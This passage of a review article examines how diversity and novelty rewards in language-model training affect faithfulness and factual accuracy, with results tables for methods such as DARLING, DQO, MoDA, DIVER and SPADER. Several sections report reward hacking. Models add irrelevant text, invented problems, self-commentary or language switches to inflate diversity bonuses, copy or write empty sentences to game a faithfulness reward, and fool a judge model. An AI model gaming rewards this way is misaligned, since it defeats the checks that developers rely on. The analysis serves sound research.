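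Pushing a model towards the source's wording still improves faithfulness. *BLooP* (Iyer and Caragea, 2026) raised the score of any token that would continue a two-token sequence from the article. For Llama 3.1 8B, this made those tokens about 20 times as likely relative to other tokens. Human raters found the summaries significantly more faithful and no less readable. Longer reasoning is not a reliable substitute. *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (Yuan and Zhang, 2025) found that a larger reasoning budget could even reduce factual consistency.

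The most detailed recent evidence on rewards comes from long answers based on retrieved passages, a task close to summarisation. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, found that sentences that Qwen3.5-9B wrote itself were unsupported 3.7 times as often as those it copied. If s_c is the share of copied sentences that the passages support, s_a is the share for self-written ones, and ρ is the fraction of sentences that are copied, then

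faithfulness reward = s_a + ρ × (s_c − s_a)

A model can therefore raise this reward by copying more, without becoming any better at writing supported sentences. Pham and colleagues trained the model with this reward alone and with two common safeguards:

| Training | Supported sentences | Copied words | Answer length | Empty sentences | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 words | 21.5% | 6.1% |
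| Faithfulness reward | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 words | 18.1% | 0.0% |
| With a KL penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 words | 28.5% | 14.7% |
| With a copying penalty | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 words | 67.4% | 64.5% |

An "empty" sentence is one that the checker accepts when given only the question, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. The copying penalty, which resembles the 2018 novelty reward, produced new wording without lowering the share of supported sentences, but mostly because the model refused to answer or wrote empty sentences.

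Their own reward credits a sentence only if it is not mostly copied, is not empty, and is supported by the passages. It also compares each sentence with all the other sentences sampled for the same question, so a copied sentence gets no credit for appearing in a good answer. Under this reward, the false sentence about a physics prize would get no credit as long as the checker detected the error.

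They tested it on 20 combinations of models and question sets. In every one, the model's self-written sentences became more reliable, and the model wrote more supported sentences. The median error rate among self-written sentences fell by 38%, and the median number of supported ones rose by 46%. Two judge models rated the complete answers about as highly as the original model's answers.

Copied text is therefore still safer than new text in a recent model, but a reward that requires both new wording and support from the source can improve the trade-off between novelty and faithfulness. None of these newer studies varies novelty step by step and has people check the results, as Dreyer and colleagues did, so we do not know how steeply faithfulness now falls as novelty increases.

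## Training with diversity rewards on open-ended tasks

Open-ended tasks, such as writing a joke, a short story or a shopping tip, have no source text to check the answer against, unlike news summarization. For these tasks, the quality score usually comes from a model of human preferences, and a judge model then evaluates the trained system, typically by picking the better of two answers. Neither model looks up the facts in an answer.

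The three main studies therefore provide little evidence about factual accuracy. Li and colleagues did not test it for their DARLING method, nor did Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) for the DQO method in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*. *Forty Shades of Blue* reports scores on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, but its model was tested without the instructions that make it give varied answers.

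### Multiplying quality by difference in meaning

DARLING rewards each of eight answers to a prompt with the preference model's score multiplied by the share of the other seven answers that a classifier labels as different in meaning. Li and colleagues trained the classifier on NoveltyBench's human labels, and it matched human labels on 78% of held-out pairs.

Two Llama models were trained with DARLING on 10,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred each model's answer to one from GPT-4 Turbo on the AlpacaEval benchmark, corrected for answer length. The creative writing column shows an Elo rating computed from another judge model's pairwise comparisons.

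| Model | Training | AlpacaEval win rate | Creative writing | Distinct answers (NoveltyBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | None | 31.9% | 636 | 5.28 |
| Llama 8B | Quality only (GRPO) | 48.7% | 659 | 2.08 |
| Llama 8B | DARLING | 55.2% | 905 | 5.49 |
| Llama 70B | None | 44.6% | 737 | 2.95 |
| Llama 70B | Quality only (GRPO) | 73.3% | 1,261 | 2.31 |
| Llama 70B | DARLING | 80.4% | 1,531 | 4.26 |

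DARLING raised quality in both models. It kept diversity close to its original level in the smaller model and increased it in the larger one. Li and colleagues found that its advantage over quality-only training held across sampling temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2.

Li and colleagues argue that rewarding diversity improves quality because the model explores more during training, but the diversity bonus accounts for less than half of the 8B model's rise in win rate from 48.7% with quality-only training to 55.2% with DARLING. The rest comes from not dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, a step that the quality-only training in the table includes and DARLING omits. When Li and colleagues dropped that step from quality-only training too, the win rate rose to 52.6%. On the creative prompts of ArenaHard, another judged benchmark, the bonus made almost no difference (68.8% with it,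 68.1% without).

The increase in diversity comes from the bonus, since quality-only training without the division still gave only 2.28 distinct answers. The bonus worked much better without the division, giving 5.49 distinct answers compared with 3.35 when the division was kept.

ArenaHard also has difficult mathematics and coding prompts, where correctness matters more. DARLING's win rate on them was 31.1%, compared with 33.9% for quality-only training. The margins of error overlap, so this is at most weak evidence that DARLING does worse on these prompts.

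When Li and colleagues added the two parts of the reward instead of multiplying them, the AlpacaEval win rate was slightly lower (53.2% against 55.2%), and so was the number of distinct answers (5.23 against 5.49). On both sets of ArenaHard prompts, adding scored slightly higher, but the difference was within the margin of error. They chose multiplication mainly because it doesn't require a weight for the bonus.

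The formula allows the preference model's score to be negative, and multiplying a negative score by diversity penalises an unusual bad answer more than a common one. For example, a poor answer that scores −2 gets a reward of −2 if it differs from all seven other answers, but −0.86 if it differs from only three. Differential smoothing does much the same deliberately. The larger penalty would help accuracy only if the preference model gave false answers negative scores.

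### Results on mathematics and a hacked bonus

DARLING's only direct evidence on correctness comes from mathematics competitions, where a program checks the final answer. The classifier for these runs judges whether two solutions use different strategies. Li and colleagues averaged the results over four competition benchmarks:

| Model | Training | One attempt correct | At least one of 128 correct |
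|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Quality only | 23.4% | 53.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | DARLING | 26.9% | 61.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Quality only | 32.2% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | DARLING | 36.1% | 70.2% |

The text of the paper gives the larger model's single-attempt gain as 1.9 points, but the gains in the paper's full results average 3.9 points. The model's solutions became more varied and, by either figure, more often correct.

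Li and colleagues got worse results when they replaced DARLING's classifier with a cruder measure, the share of a response's four-word sequences that appear in none of the other responses. On chat prompts, GPT-4o rated the responses about as highly as DARLING's, but the number of distinct answers was only 3.59. On mathematics, the smaller model's single-attempt accuracy fell to 22.5%, lower than with quality-only training.

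The model had learned to raise the bonus without finding new solutions. It sometimes switched to another language, and sometimes kept writing after the final answer to comment on its own performance. After one geometry problem, it described which parts had been tough, wrote that it had "gained more confidence", and rated the question's difficulty. The program checked only the final answer, so this extra text added many new word sequences but did not affect the correctness score. The text was also largely unsupported claims about the model's own experience.

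### Varied answers with unchecked details

Some answers that Li and colleagues published show how variety can introduce factual claims. One prompt asked which shop to try first for a new leather wallet and requested a single suggestion without the thought process. The original 70B model answered "Amazon" all four times. After DARLING training, it suggested Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again.

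This set of suggestions is more useful, but each suggestion came with a list of specific reasons. According to one answer, buying from Bellroy's site usually includes a three-year warranty. According to another, buying directly from Bellroy is usually cheaper than buying from resellers, and according to a third, Coach's site has a feature for comparing products. The original answers included no such claims, and nobody checked whether the new ones were true.

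Li and colleagues describe the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully distinct because they give different reasons. If the classifier also judges them distinct, a model can earn the diversity bonus by recommending the same shop for different reasons, whether or not those reasons are true.

In other examples, the added details are wrong. When asked to pick a number from 1 to 100, the original model always chose 53. The trained model chose 53, 73, 67 and 53, and three of these answers attributed the number to a cryptographically strong random number generator. This is false, because a language model picks a number by drawing tokens from its own distribution. When asked for a random animal, the trained model gave one answer about quokkas that put the area of Rottnest Island at about 11 square kilometres, when it is about 19.

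These examples don't show that the diversity bonus caused the extra claims, because Li and colleagues compare DARLING's answers only with the original model's, not with those of a model trained on quality alone. A preference model may encourage extra detail even without a diversity bonus. *Forty Shades of Blue* reports that its preference model favoured verbose answers even to questions that needed only brief ones. Counting unsupported claims in the answers of all three models would separate the effect of the bonus from that of the preference model.

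### Rewarding a group for spreading out

DQO measures the diversity of a whole group of responses. Chen and colleagues convert each response into an embedding of length 1 and put the similarities between all pairs into a matrix L. For two responses with similarity s, the matrix has 1 in both diagonal positions and s in the other two, so its determinant is

det L = 1 − s²

This is the squared area of the parallelogram that the two embeddings span. It is 1 for unrelated responses (s = 0) and 0 for identical ones (s = 1). The reward uses the logarithm of the determinant, which falls without limit as the responses become identical and makes training unstable. Chen and colleagues therefore add 1 to each diagonal entry. For two responses, the bonus becomes

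group bonus = α × ln(4 − s²)

where α is the weight of the bonus. To work out how much one response contributes, they subtract the value for the group without it. With α = 1, each of the two responses then gets ln((4 − s²)/2), which is 0.41 if they are identical, 0.63 if their similarity is 0.5, and 0.69 if they are unrelated.

Small factual errors barely increase the bonus, but the formula can reward large inventions as much as real variety unless the quality score penalizes them. Suppose two biographies of Marie Curie are identical except that one gives the wrong birth year. Their similarity might be 0.99, so the error would raise each one's bonus only from 0.405 to 0.412. If the second biography instead invented a new career for her, the similarity might fall to 0.5 and the bonus would be 0.63. A true biography about a different part of her life could get the same bonus.

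Chen and colleagues chose the determinant because the average distance between pairs of answers can be high even when the answers form a few tight clusters. They tested this by asking models to recommend a city and give a reason. In 100 answers, a model trained on quality alone recommended Tokyo 97 times. A model trained with a bonus for average distance recommended New Orleans or Asheville 85 times. The DQO model recommended 11 different cities, most often Budapest (45 times). The researchers counted the cities but didn't check the reasons.

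The larger tests used models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The table shows results for general instructions, scored by a preference model, and for school mathematics problems from GSM8K, scored by the share of correct answers. Diversity is the share of four-word sequences that are distinct across ten responses.

| Task | Training | Diversity | One response | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
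| Instructions | Quality only | 64% | 5.65 | 8.39 |
| Instructions | DQO | 69% | 5.92 | 8.74 |
| Mathematics | Quality only | 32% | 76.8% | 87.9% |
| Mathematics | DQO | 42% | 76.3% | 91.2% |

The quality gain on instructions is hard to interpret. The ratings come from the same preference model that supplied the training reward, so they aren't an independent check. The paper also reports two scores for the same DQO settings, 5.92 in the main results and 6.56 in the appendix, and the difference between them is larger than the gain over quality-only training.

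The mathematics results are more informative because they measure correctness. Single-answer accuracy barely changed as diversity rose, and was 77.7% even with α = 5. But when Chen and colleagues set α to 2 and added only 0.1 to the diagonal instead of 1, which rewards diversity much more strongly, accuracy fell from 76.7% to 63.5%. The chance that at least one of ten answers was right barely changed (91.3%, compared with 92.7%), so the model could still find the right answer, but less reliably on any single attempt.

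Chen and colleagues also trained a model to summarise news articles. They rated the summaries with the preference model but did not measure whether the summaries were faithful to the articles.

### Correct answers followed by irrelevant text

DQO's mathematics training used a preference model because a quality score based only on the final answer had failed. With that score, the language model learned to answer correctly and then add irrelevant text, which raised the diversity bonus without lowering the quality score. In response to a question about gold and silver coins, it gave the correct total of 110, then wrote an unrelated multiple-choice question about powers of five and started to solve it.

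Chen and colleagues tried multiplying the bonus by the similarity between the prompt and the response, so that off-topic responses would earn less. The model adapted to this change. For example, when asked how many hours Bobby's lunches and breaks add up to, it correctly answered five, then made up a problem about walking Bobby's dog.

Scoring the whole response with a preference model stopped the hacking, because irrelevant text then lowered the quality score. The earlier reward, like the one in DARLING's word-sequence experiment, left part of the response unscored for quality, so the diversity bonus rewarded the model for filling that part with anything new.

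However, scoring the whole response discourages only text that the preference model penalizes. The model can easily detect a stray mathematics problem at the end of an answer, but it may not penalize a made-up warranty in a shopping recommendation, because the claim is relevant and sounds helpful.

### Preference pairs, curiosity and creativity markers

Other methods encourage variety without adding a diversity bonus to each response's reward. Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO) samples several responses to a prompt, scores them for quality, and uses them to build preference pairs for DPO. The preferred response is the most diverse of the high-scoring ones, and the rejected response is the least diverse of the low-scoring ones.

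A false answer that passes DivPO's quality threshold can become the one the model learns to prefer. When Li and colleagues trained the 8B Llama model with DivPO, it gave 4.34 distinct answers on NoveltyBench, more than with quality-only GRPO but fewer than with DARLING. Its AlpacaEval win rate was 43.5%, lower than with either of the other two methods.

Li and colleagues describe Creative Preference Optimization as a softer variant of DivPO that also optimises preferences for quality and diversity. *CreativeInstruct* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) compared an 8B Llama model trained this way with the ordinary version. The model trained this way wrote more varied stories (an average embedding distance of 0.35, against 0.31), but a judge model rated them less relevant to the prompt (3.09 out of 5, against 3.99).

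Curiosity-driven RLHF (CD-RLHF) instead rewards a model for producing text that a separate network predicts poorly. Text may be hard to predict because it is original or because it is wrong, so this reward can't protect accuracy unless it is combined with the quality score.

CreativeInstruct itself uses no diversity reward. Its training examples combine text from two versions of a model, one from before it was trained to follow instructions and one from after. The earlier version tends to write more varied text. A routing program uses the earlier version for words where the probability is spread over many options, and the later version for punctuation and more predictable words. Sahu and colleagues put markers around the passages from the earlier version and fine-tuned the later version on 12,000 such examples. The trained model inserts the markers itself and writes more varied text between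 them.

On story prompts, this raised the 8B Llama model's average embedding distance from 0.31 to 0.46. People rated CreativeInstruct's stories more creative than the ordinary models' in 70.3% of comparisons. Sahu and colleagues state that the method doesn't sacrifice quality, but the judge model's scores for coherence and relevance fell in all five models they trained. The 8B Llama model's relevance score, for example, fell from 3.99 to 3.39. Scores from a separate model of writing quality rose for four of the five models, by as much as 0.7 points on a ten-point scale, and fell by about 1.1 points for the fifth, Qwen3 32B.

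These scores don't measure factual accuracy, which matters little in fiction. Using the method for factual writing would be riskier because the routing rule can't distinguish cases where the model lacks knowledge from cases where a sentence has many good continuations. Training could therefore teach the model to be creative where its knowledge is weakest.

### Accuracy under a gated bonus

*Forty Shades of Blue* provides the most direct evidence on accuracy. Its MoDA method trains a model to answer in six numbered roles and gives a bonus reward for unusual answers that pass a quality check. The title comes from a test in which the trained model was asked for a shade of blue and named 40 different shades in 100 answers, more than twice as many as the original model. Without a role instruction, the model answers in its ordinary mode.

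The study also reran DARLING and DivPO training on Qwen3-8B, using two versions of DARLING with different prompts. The table shows results with step-by-step thinking turned off. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and diversity is the average embedding distance on open-ended chat prompts.

| Training | School mathematics | MMLU | TruthfulQA | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 82.0% | 22.2% | 0.13 |
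| DARLING, chat prompts | 77.9% | 55.0% | 43.2% | 0.19 |
| DARLING, mixed prompts | 63.5% | 63.0% | 52.4% | 0.20 |
| DivPO | 80.5% | 81.0% | 37.7% | 0.27 |
| MoDA | 86.7% | 81.0% | 57.9% | 0.48 |

All four trained models scored higher on TruthfulQA than the original model. The original scored 22.2%, close to what guessing would give, but 64.9% when it could think first, so the improvement doesn't show that diversity rewards made the models more truthful. Training may have helped them use knowledge they already had, or give answers in the right format. With thinking turned on, MoDA scored 67.2%, about the same as the original, and DivPO scored clearly lower, at 55.3%.

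Results for other models are also inconsistent. MoDA barely changed TruthfulQA accuracy in an 8B Llama model (53.4% before, 54.7% after) but lowered it by about ten points in GLM-4-9B, even though GLM-4-9B's score on school mathematics rose from 21.8% to 84.9%. A jump that large suggests the original model often failed to give a usable answer, which makes its other score changes harder to interpret.

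DARLING's large losses on MMLU are more worrying, even allowing for standard errors of four to five points. But they come from a competing team's reproduction on a different base model, and there is no matching run of ordinary GRPO with the same preference model. The training setup may have caused the losses instead of the diversity bonus.

*Forty Shades of Blue* concludes that MoDA beats the other methods on both diversity and quality. Its main comparison, however, measures diversity in the diverse mode and benchmark accuracy in the ordinary mode, so the two numbers describe different answers. An ablation fills part of this gap by measuring average accuracy on seven benchmarks in both modes:

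| Reward | Ordinary mode | Diverse mode | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 63.2% | 61.8% | 0.13 |
| Bonus added, weight 1 | 67.4% | 68.0% | 0.20 |
| Bonus added, weight 10 | 64.5% | 5.7% | 0.98 |
| Bonus added, weight 100 | 61.6% | 5.4% | 0.97 |
| Gated bonus, weight 100 (MoDA) | 73.2% | 71.6% | 0.26 |

With the same weight of 100, the gated model kept almost all of its accuracy in the diverse mode, while the ungated one lost nearly all of it. This supports the prediction that a gate makes the choice of weight much less risky. But the ungated average of about 5% is far below what guessing would give on the multiple-choice tests, so the ungated models must usually have failed to give a usable answer. Their scores therefore reflect a general breakdown more than a rise in plausible false statements.

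The gated model's 71.6% was also measured at a fairly low level of diversity. MoDA's diversity score is 0.26 in this ablation but 0.48 in the main results, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The 71.6% may therefore not hold for the more diverse model.

One printed example shows how a varied set of answers can include an invalid one. The prompt asked for a random chess move in response to White's opening move 1. b3. The original model mostly answered 1... d5, which is legal, but it sometimes wrongly described this pawn move as developing a knight. After MoDA training, three of the roles gave three different legal replies, and a fourth answered 2. d4, which is a move for White. Another answer described a line beginning with 1. b3 as a variant of the Sicilian Defence, which begins with 1. e4 c5. False explanations appeared both before and after training, but the invalid move appeared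 only among the varied answers.

*Forty Shades of Blue* acknowledges that more varied output may be misleading or unsupported, especially in medicine and law, and suggests combining the diverse mode with retrieval or verification.

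## Training with diversity rewards where answers can be checked

When a question has a known answer, a program can check the model's final answer against it. Researchers can then use a gated bonus, which rewards diversity only in correct responses, and measure directly whether it makes the model more or less accurate. Most of this work uses mathematics problems, though two recent methods also cover factual questions.

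### Which responses should earn the bonus

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, compared four ways of paying the same bonus. Their method, DIVER, samples eight solutions to each problem and measures how different each one is from the other seven. One measure, textual diversity, is high when a solution shares few word sequences with the others. The other, equational diversity, is the share of a solution's formulas that appear in none of the others. A correct solution gets

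reward = 1 + 0.1 × min(diversity, 0.65)

and an incorrect one gets 0. The three alternatives paid the bonus to incorrect solutions only, to all solutions, or to all solutions with a penalty for length.

Test accuracy fell steeply whenever incorrect solutions could earn the bonus. Without the length penalty, the solutions also grew far longer during training, because a long text has more room to differ from the others. The penalty stopped most of this growth, but accuracy stayed poor. Only limiting the bonus to correct solutions prevented the steep drop in accuracy.

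A bonus this small can do so much damage because GRPO divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all eight solutions to a hard problem are wrong, and one has a diversity of 0.6 while the others have 0.5. If wrong solutions can earn the bonus, the rewards are 0.06 and 0.05, and the unusual solution has an advantage of +2.65. A single correct solution among seven wrong ones, with no bonus, would have the same advantage. On problems that the model can't yet solve, training therefore favours unusual errors as strongly as it would favour a correct solution, however small the weight. Under the gated bonus, a group with no correct solution gives no training signal. Dividing by the standard deviation may also be why DIVER's accuracy barely changed when Hu and colleagues varied the weight.

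The paper also presents a proof that the bonus leaves the best policy unchanged at any weight, but this guarantee doesn't hold. The proof treats the bonus as a series of small rewards for each gain in diversity as the text grows. These rewards add up to the diversity of the finished solution, so a more unusual solution gets a higher total. The guarantee would hold only if the total were the same for every solution. The failed versions also show that the gate is needed to maintain accuracy.

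The main tests used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and six sets of competition and school mathematics problems. The table's first row is ordinary GRPO with the looser clipping rule that DIVER also uses. Entropy-RL restrains the updates that make the model's token choices less varied, and pass@k training rewards the model for getting at least one of several attempts right.

| Training | Textual diversity | Equational diversity | One attempt correct | At least one of eight correct |
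|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.81 | 0.58 | 40.7% | 57.4% |
| Entropy-RL | 0.55 | 0.29 | 41.8% | 58.0% |
| Pass@k training | 0.44 | 0.20 | 41.5% | 56.3% |
| DIVER | 0.70 | 0.48 | 43.1% | 60.8% |

DIVER was the most accurate method but not the most diverse. Adding the bonus lowered both diversity scores relative to GRPO. These scores cover wrong solutions as well as right ones, so some of GRPO's extra variety was probably in its errors.

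A simpler experiment gives cleaner evidence that variety helps. Hu and colleagues sampled twice as many solutions as they needed. They then trained one model on the most varied half and another on the least varied half, with no bonus for either. The model trained on the varied solutions scored 1.8 points higher than the other on mathematics and 2.6 points higher on other subjects.

DIVER also outperformed GRPO outside mathematics. It scored 41.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 36.2% for GRPO, and 51.0% on the general knowledge test MMLU-Pro, compared with 47.2%. Both tests are multiple-choice, so the scores measure whether the chosen answers are correct, not whether the reasoning contains false statements.

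### New approaches or new phrasing

DIVER's measures don't show whether two solutions use different methods. In their study of strategy and phrasing, Lee and colleagues retrained smaller Qwen models with DIVER and with DQO, which rewards embedding distance. They used GPT-5.2 to group correct solutions by approach, defined as the mathematical tools, the way of setting up the problem, or the viewpoint. Its groupings agreed with human labels on 85% of pairs, and two human annotators agreed with each other on 80%. The table shows accuracy on olympiad problems and the average number of approaches among 16 correct solutions to the same problem.

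| Training | Correct (3B model) | Approaches (3B) | Correct (7B model) | Approaches (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2% | 2.30 | 19.1% | 1.96 |
| GRPO | 27.8% | 1.79 | 37.1% | 1.76 |
| DQO | 26.5% | 1.85 | 31.9% | 1.51 |
| DIVER, textual | 28.2% | 1.52 | 38.4% | 1.52 |
| DIVER, equational | 29.3% | 1.88 | 39.4% | 1.57 |

DIVER maintained its own diversity scores during training, but the trained models used fewer approaches than the original model in every case, and usually fewer than models trained with GRPO. About 81% of the later gain in textual diversity came from greater differences between solutions that used the same approach. DIVER made the models more accurate, but its diversity scores mostly reflected new ways of writing up the same approaches.

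Lee and colleagues then tried rewarding new approaches directly. During training, a Qwen judge grouped the correct solutions, and those in smaller groups earned more reward. In one version, the number of approaches fell by 18% according to the Qwen judge but by 38% according to GPT-5.2. The model had learned to write solutions that looked different to the Qwen judge in particular. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than GRPO's (29.7% against 27.8%), presumably because incorrect solutions could not earn the bonus. Restricting the bonus to correct solutions can thus protect accuracy even when the model exploits the diversity measure, provided that the correctness check is sound.

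### Rewarding answers the model has rarely given

Another way to avoid rewarding mere differences in phrasing is to compare only final answers. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, found that models gave fewer than 50 different final answers per mathematics problem on average, even over many samples, so a program can count them. They also found that ordinary training reduces the variety of answers to problems the model has never solved, apparently because habits learned on solved problems carry over. The model at first solved new problems faster during training than the original model did through repeated sampling, but it eventually solved fewer with the same number of samples.

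Their basic bonus for an answer is

bonus = 1/√N

where N is the number of times the model has given that answer to that problem. A new answer earns 1, and one that the model has given 100 times earns 0.1. Since a problem has only one correct final answer, most of the rare answers that earn this bonus are wrong.

This helped the models solve more training problems but did not reliably help on new ones. In three of four combinations of model and training set, test accuracy at the best point of each run was slightly lower than with ordinary GRPO. Song and colleagues suspect that revisiting answers already known to be wrong does harm.

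Subtracting a constant from the bonus worked better. If the constant is 0.5, an answer earns a positive amount the first three times it appears, nothing the fourth time and a growing penalty after that. This version raised test accuracy in all four combinations, by 1.0 to 2.5 points. So a bonus can improve accuracy even when wrong answers receive it. It probably succeeded where some versions of DIVER failed because no wrong answer keeps earning a bonus for long, and writing more text earns nothing. Song and colleagues also left the final answer's tokens out of the update, so the training reinforced only the reasoning that led to the answer.

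A bonus based on past counts encourages exploration during training, but the finished model's output may not be varied. The model could give the same rare answer eight times in a row, then move on to another. To get varied output, Song and colleagues instead penalise an answer for each other sample in the current group that matches it. But a model could avoid this penalty by giving the same eight different answers in every round, without ever finding new ones.

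In groups of eight samples, the penalty for matching answers raised the average number of different answers from 2.88 to 3.23. Nearly all of the increase was on unsolved problems, where the average rose from 4.81 to 5.39. On solved problems it stayed at about 2.28. Most of the extra variety therefore came from additional wrong answers to problems the model was already getting wrong, but test accuracy still rose by 0.5 to 1.1 points.

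### Keeping correct solutions that training would drop

Some problems have several correct answers, and a checker can then identify which one the model found. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, built a benchmark of such problems called ModeBench. Its five kinds of task include colouring the points of a network so that no linked pair matches, and writing Python programs. If q is the share of correct responses that give a particular solution, diversity is

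1 − Σ q²

The diversity score is the probability that two correct responses give different solutions. It is 0.5 when two solutions are equally common and 0.18 when one of the two accounts for 90% of correct responses. Wrong answers don't count, so a model can't raise the score by making errors.

Training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on correctness alone lowered this score in 14 of 15 comparisons. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way. After training, it did so for as few as 22, depending on the method. Highly accurate models can also lack diversity. GPT-5.6 Sol coloured the network correctly in all 1,024 responses to 128 harder problems, but 95% of pairs of responses to the same problem had identical colourings.

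Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026), in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, explain how equally good solutions disappear. They simulated training on a problem with two kinds of correct solution, each earning a reward of 1. By chance, one kind appears more often in a small group of samples, so training reinforces it more, and it becomes more common still. In 92% of 900 runs, one kind became so rare that its expected count fell below one per group. Only 2.6% of those runs recovered within the next 200 updates. A diversity bonus can't help at that point because it can only reward solutions the model still samples.

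Both teams therefore store verified solutions and keep training on them. D'Aliberti and colleagues save one example of each solution the model finds and train on all of them equally, however often each one appeared. Adding this to an existing training method raised accuracy and diversity on all five kinds of task and at three model sizes. Li, Galhotra and Cardie save correct solutions from the original model and train again on those the model has become less likely to produce. On six mathematics benchmarks, their half-billion-parameter model was right 24.9% of the time on a single attempt, about the same as with GRPO (24.8%). Given eight attempts, it solved 46.9% of problems at least once, compared with 45.4% with GRPO.

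Diversity rewards did much worse in the same comparison. Single-attempt accuracy was 14.7% for DQO and 5.3% for R1-Zero-Div. A method that gives a larger reward for correct solutions with a low probability scored 16.4%, so limiting a bonus to correct answers isn't always enough to protect accuracy. These models are small, and the results come from a paper that proposes a competing method. On a model three times as large, R1-Zero-Div scored slightly above GRPO. But DQO also scored below GRPO in the retraining by Lee and colleagues, who had no competing method to promote.

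### Questions with many correct facts

Mathematics tests a model's reasoning more than its knowledge of facts. Shi, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SPADER*, apply a diversity bonus to factual questions with long lists of correct answers, such as the municipalities in a county. Their model searches a copy of Wikipedia several times, then writes its list. Sixteen runs work on each question in parallel, and a run earns a reward when its search results contain a correct name that it hadn't found before:

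reward for a name = 1 + 4/(number of runs that find it)

Suppose the question is which women won the Nobel Prize in Physics before 2021. It has four correct answers. The physicist Lise Meitner, who never won, also comes up in some runs.

| Name in the search results | Runs that find it | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie | 16 | 1.25 |
| Donna Strickland | 8 | 1.50 |
| Andrea Ghez | 4 | 2.00 |
| Maria Goeppert Mayer | 1 | 5.00 |
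| Lise Meitner (false) | 1 | 0 |

The method divides these amounts by the number of correct answers and subtracts a small penalty for searching. It then scores the final list separately with F1. A list with only Curie and Goeppert Mayer scores 0.67, and adding Meitner, a wrong answer, lowers it to 0.57. The bonus thus encourages the model to search further, while F1 still penalises false names in the final list.

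Precision is the share of the names the model lists that are in the dataset's answers, and recall is the share of the dataset's answers that it lists. The results below are for Qwen3-8B on four sets of questions, with precision first and recall second. The GRPO model gets a reward only for its final list.

| Questions | GRPO | SPADER without the bonus for rare names | SPADER |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAMPARI | 42.3% / 18.2% | 30.9% / 25.9% | 47.4% / 31.2% |
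| Mintaka | 52.8% / 49.7% | 34.4% / 50.5% | 62.5% / 62.6% |
| WebQSP | 33.9% / 29.0% | 25.0% / 34.1% | 42.3% / 40.9% |
| QUEST | 16.7% / 9.2% | 9.2% / 9.5% | 23.3% / 10.9% |

The full method found more correct answers than GRPO and gave a smaller share of wrong ones on all four sets. This is the most direct evidence so far that rewarding unusual facts can coincide with higher precision.

It is less clear how much of the gain comes from rewarding rarity. Removing the bonus lowered precision by 14 to 28 points, but it also cut the largest reward for finding a name from 5 to 1, which changes the balance between searching and writing a good list. Precision without the bonus was even lower than with GRPO, so a flat reward for each name seems to hurt precision by itself. A fairer test would give every name the same reward and keep the total reward for searching unchanged. Raising the weight of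 the bonus from 4 to 8 slightly lowered F1 on all four sets.

Precision is low partly because the checker requires an exact match with the answer key, so it can count true answers as errors. When Shi and colleagues asked for the municipalities of Luzerne County in Pennsylvania, an untrained search agent listed seven places and got credit for two. It apparently got none for "Wilkes-Barre" because the answer key has "Wilkes-Barre city". SPADER listed 42 places, with a precision of 33%. Asked "Who served the country of Australia?", SPADER listed 37 names, starting with prime ministers, and scored zero because the dataset's answer key lists different people.

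### Departing from a reference answer within a margin

Many factual questions have a reference answer but no program that can recognise other ways of putting it. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DARL*, start from a method called RLPR, which rewards reasoning that makes the reference answer likely. Let r_ref be the average probability per token that the model gives the reference answer after its reasoning, and r_own the same average for the answer it actually wrote. The gap is

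Δ = max(r_ref − r_own, 0)

and the reward is

0.99 × r_ref + 0.01 × Δ, if Δ ≤ r_ref/10

Outside this margin, the second term is zero. If r_ref is 0.8, the margin is 0.08, so an answer with an r_own of 0.75 gets the bonus and one with 0.6 doesn't. If r_ref is 0.3, the margin is only 0.03, which keeps a less confident model closer to the reference.

The formula compares probabilities without checking meaning, so it can reward a wrong answer, although Huang and colleagues argue that an answer within the margin probably agrees with the reference. If the reference gives Curie's birth year as 1867 and the model writes 1876 with a slightly lower probability, the wrong year earns a bonus. The same answer would earn no bonus if its probability were equal to or above the reference's.

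The table shows accuracy with and without the bonus.

| Test | Qwen 7B, RLPR | Qwen 7B, DARL | Llama 8B, RLPR | Llama 8B, DARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 56.0% | 55.6% | 53.6% | 52.5% |
| GPQA | 37.6% | 39.4% | 36.5% | 36.9% |
| TheoremQA | 55.4% | 55.2% | 36.5% | 39.4% |
| MATH-500 | 78.0% | 76.6% | 54.1% | 52.8% |
| Minerva | 56.5% | 57.7% | 39.0% | 37.9% |
| AIME 2024 | 16.3% | 23.3% | 8.8% | 10.0% |
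| Average | 50.0% | 51.3% | 38.1% | 38.2% |

The bonus did not lower average scores, but the evidence that it helped is weak. Most of Qwen's gain comes from AIME 2024, which has just 30 problems. Without that test, Qwen's average gain is 0.2 points. On MMLU-Pro, the test that depends most on general knowledge, both models scored slightly lower with the bonus.

DARL scored much higher than RLPR on several programming, logic and writing tests. These gains are surprisingly large for a bonus that cannot exceed 0.001, so they need independent replication. Raising the bonus's weight from 0.01 to 0.05 or 0.10 lowered the average score on three of these tests, though it stayed above the score with no bonus.

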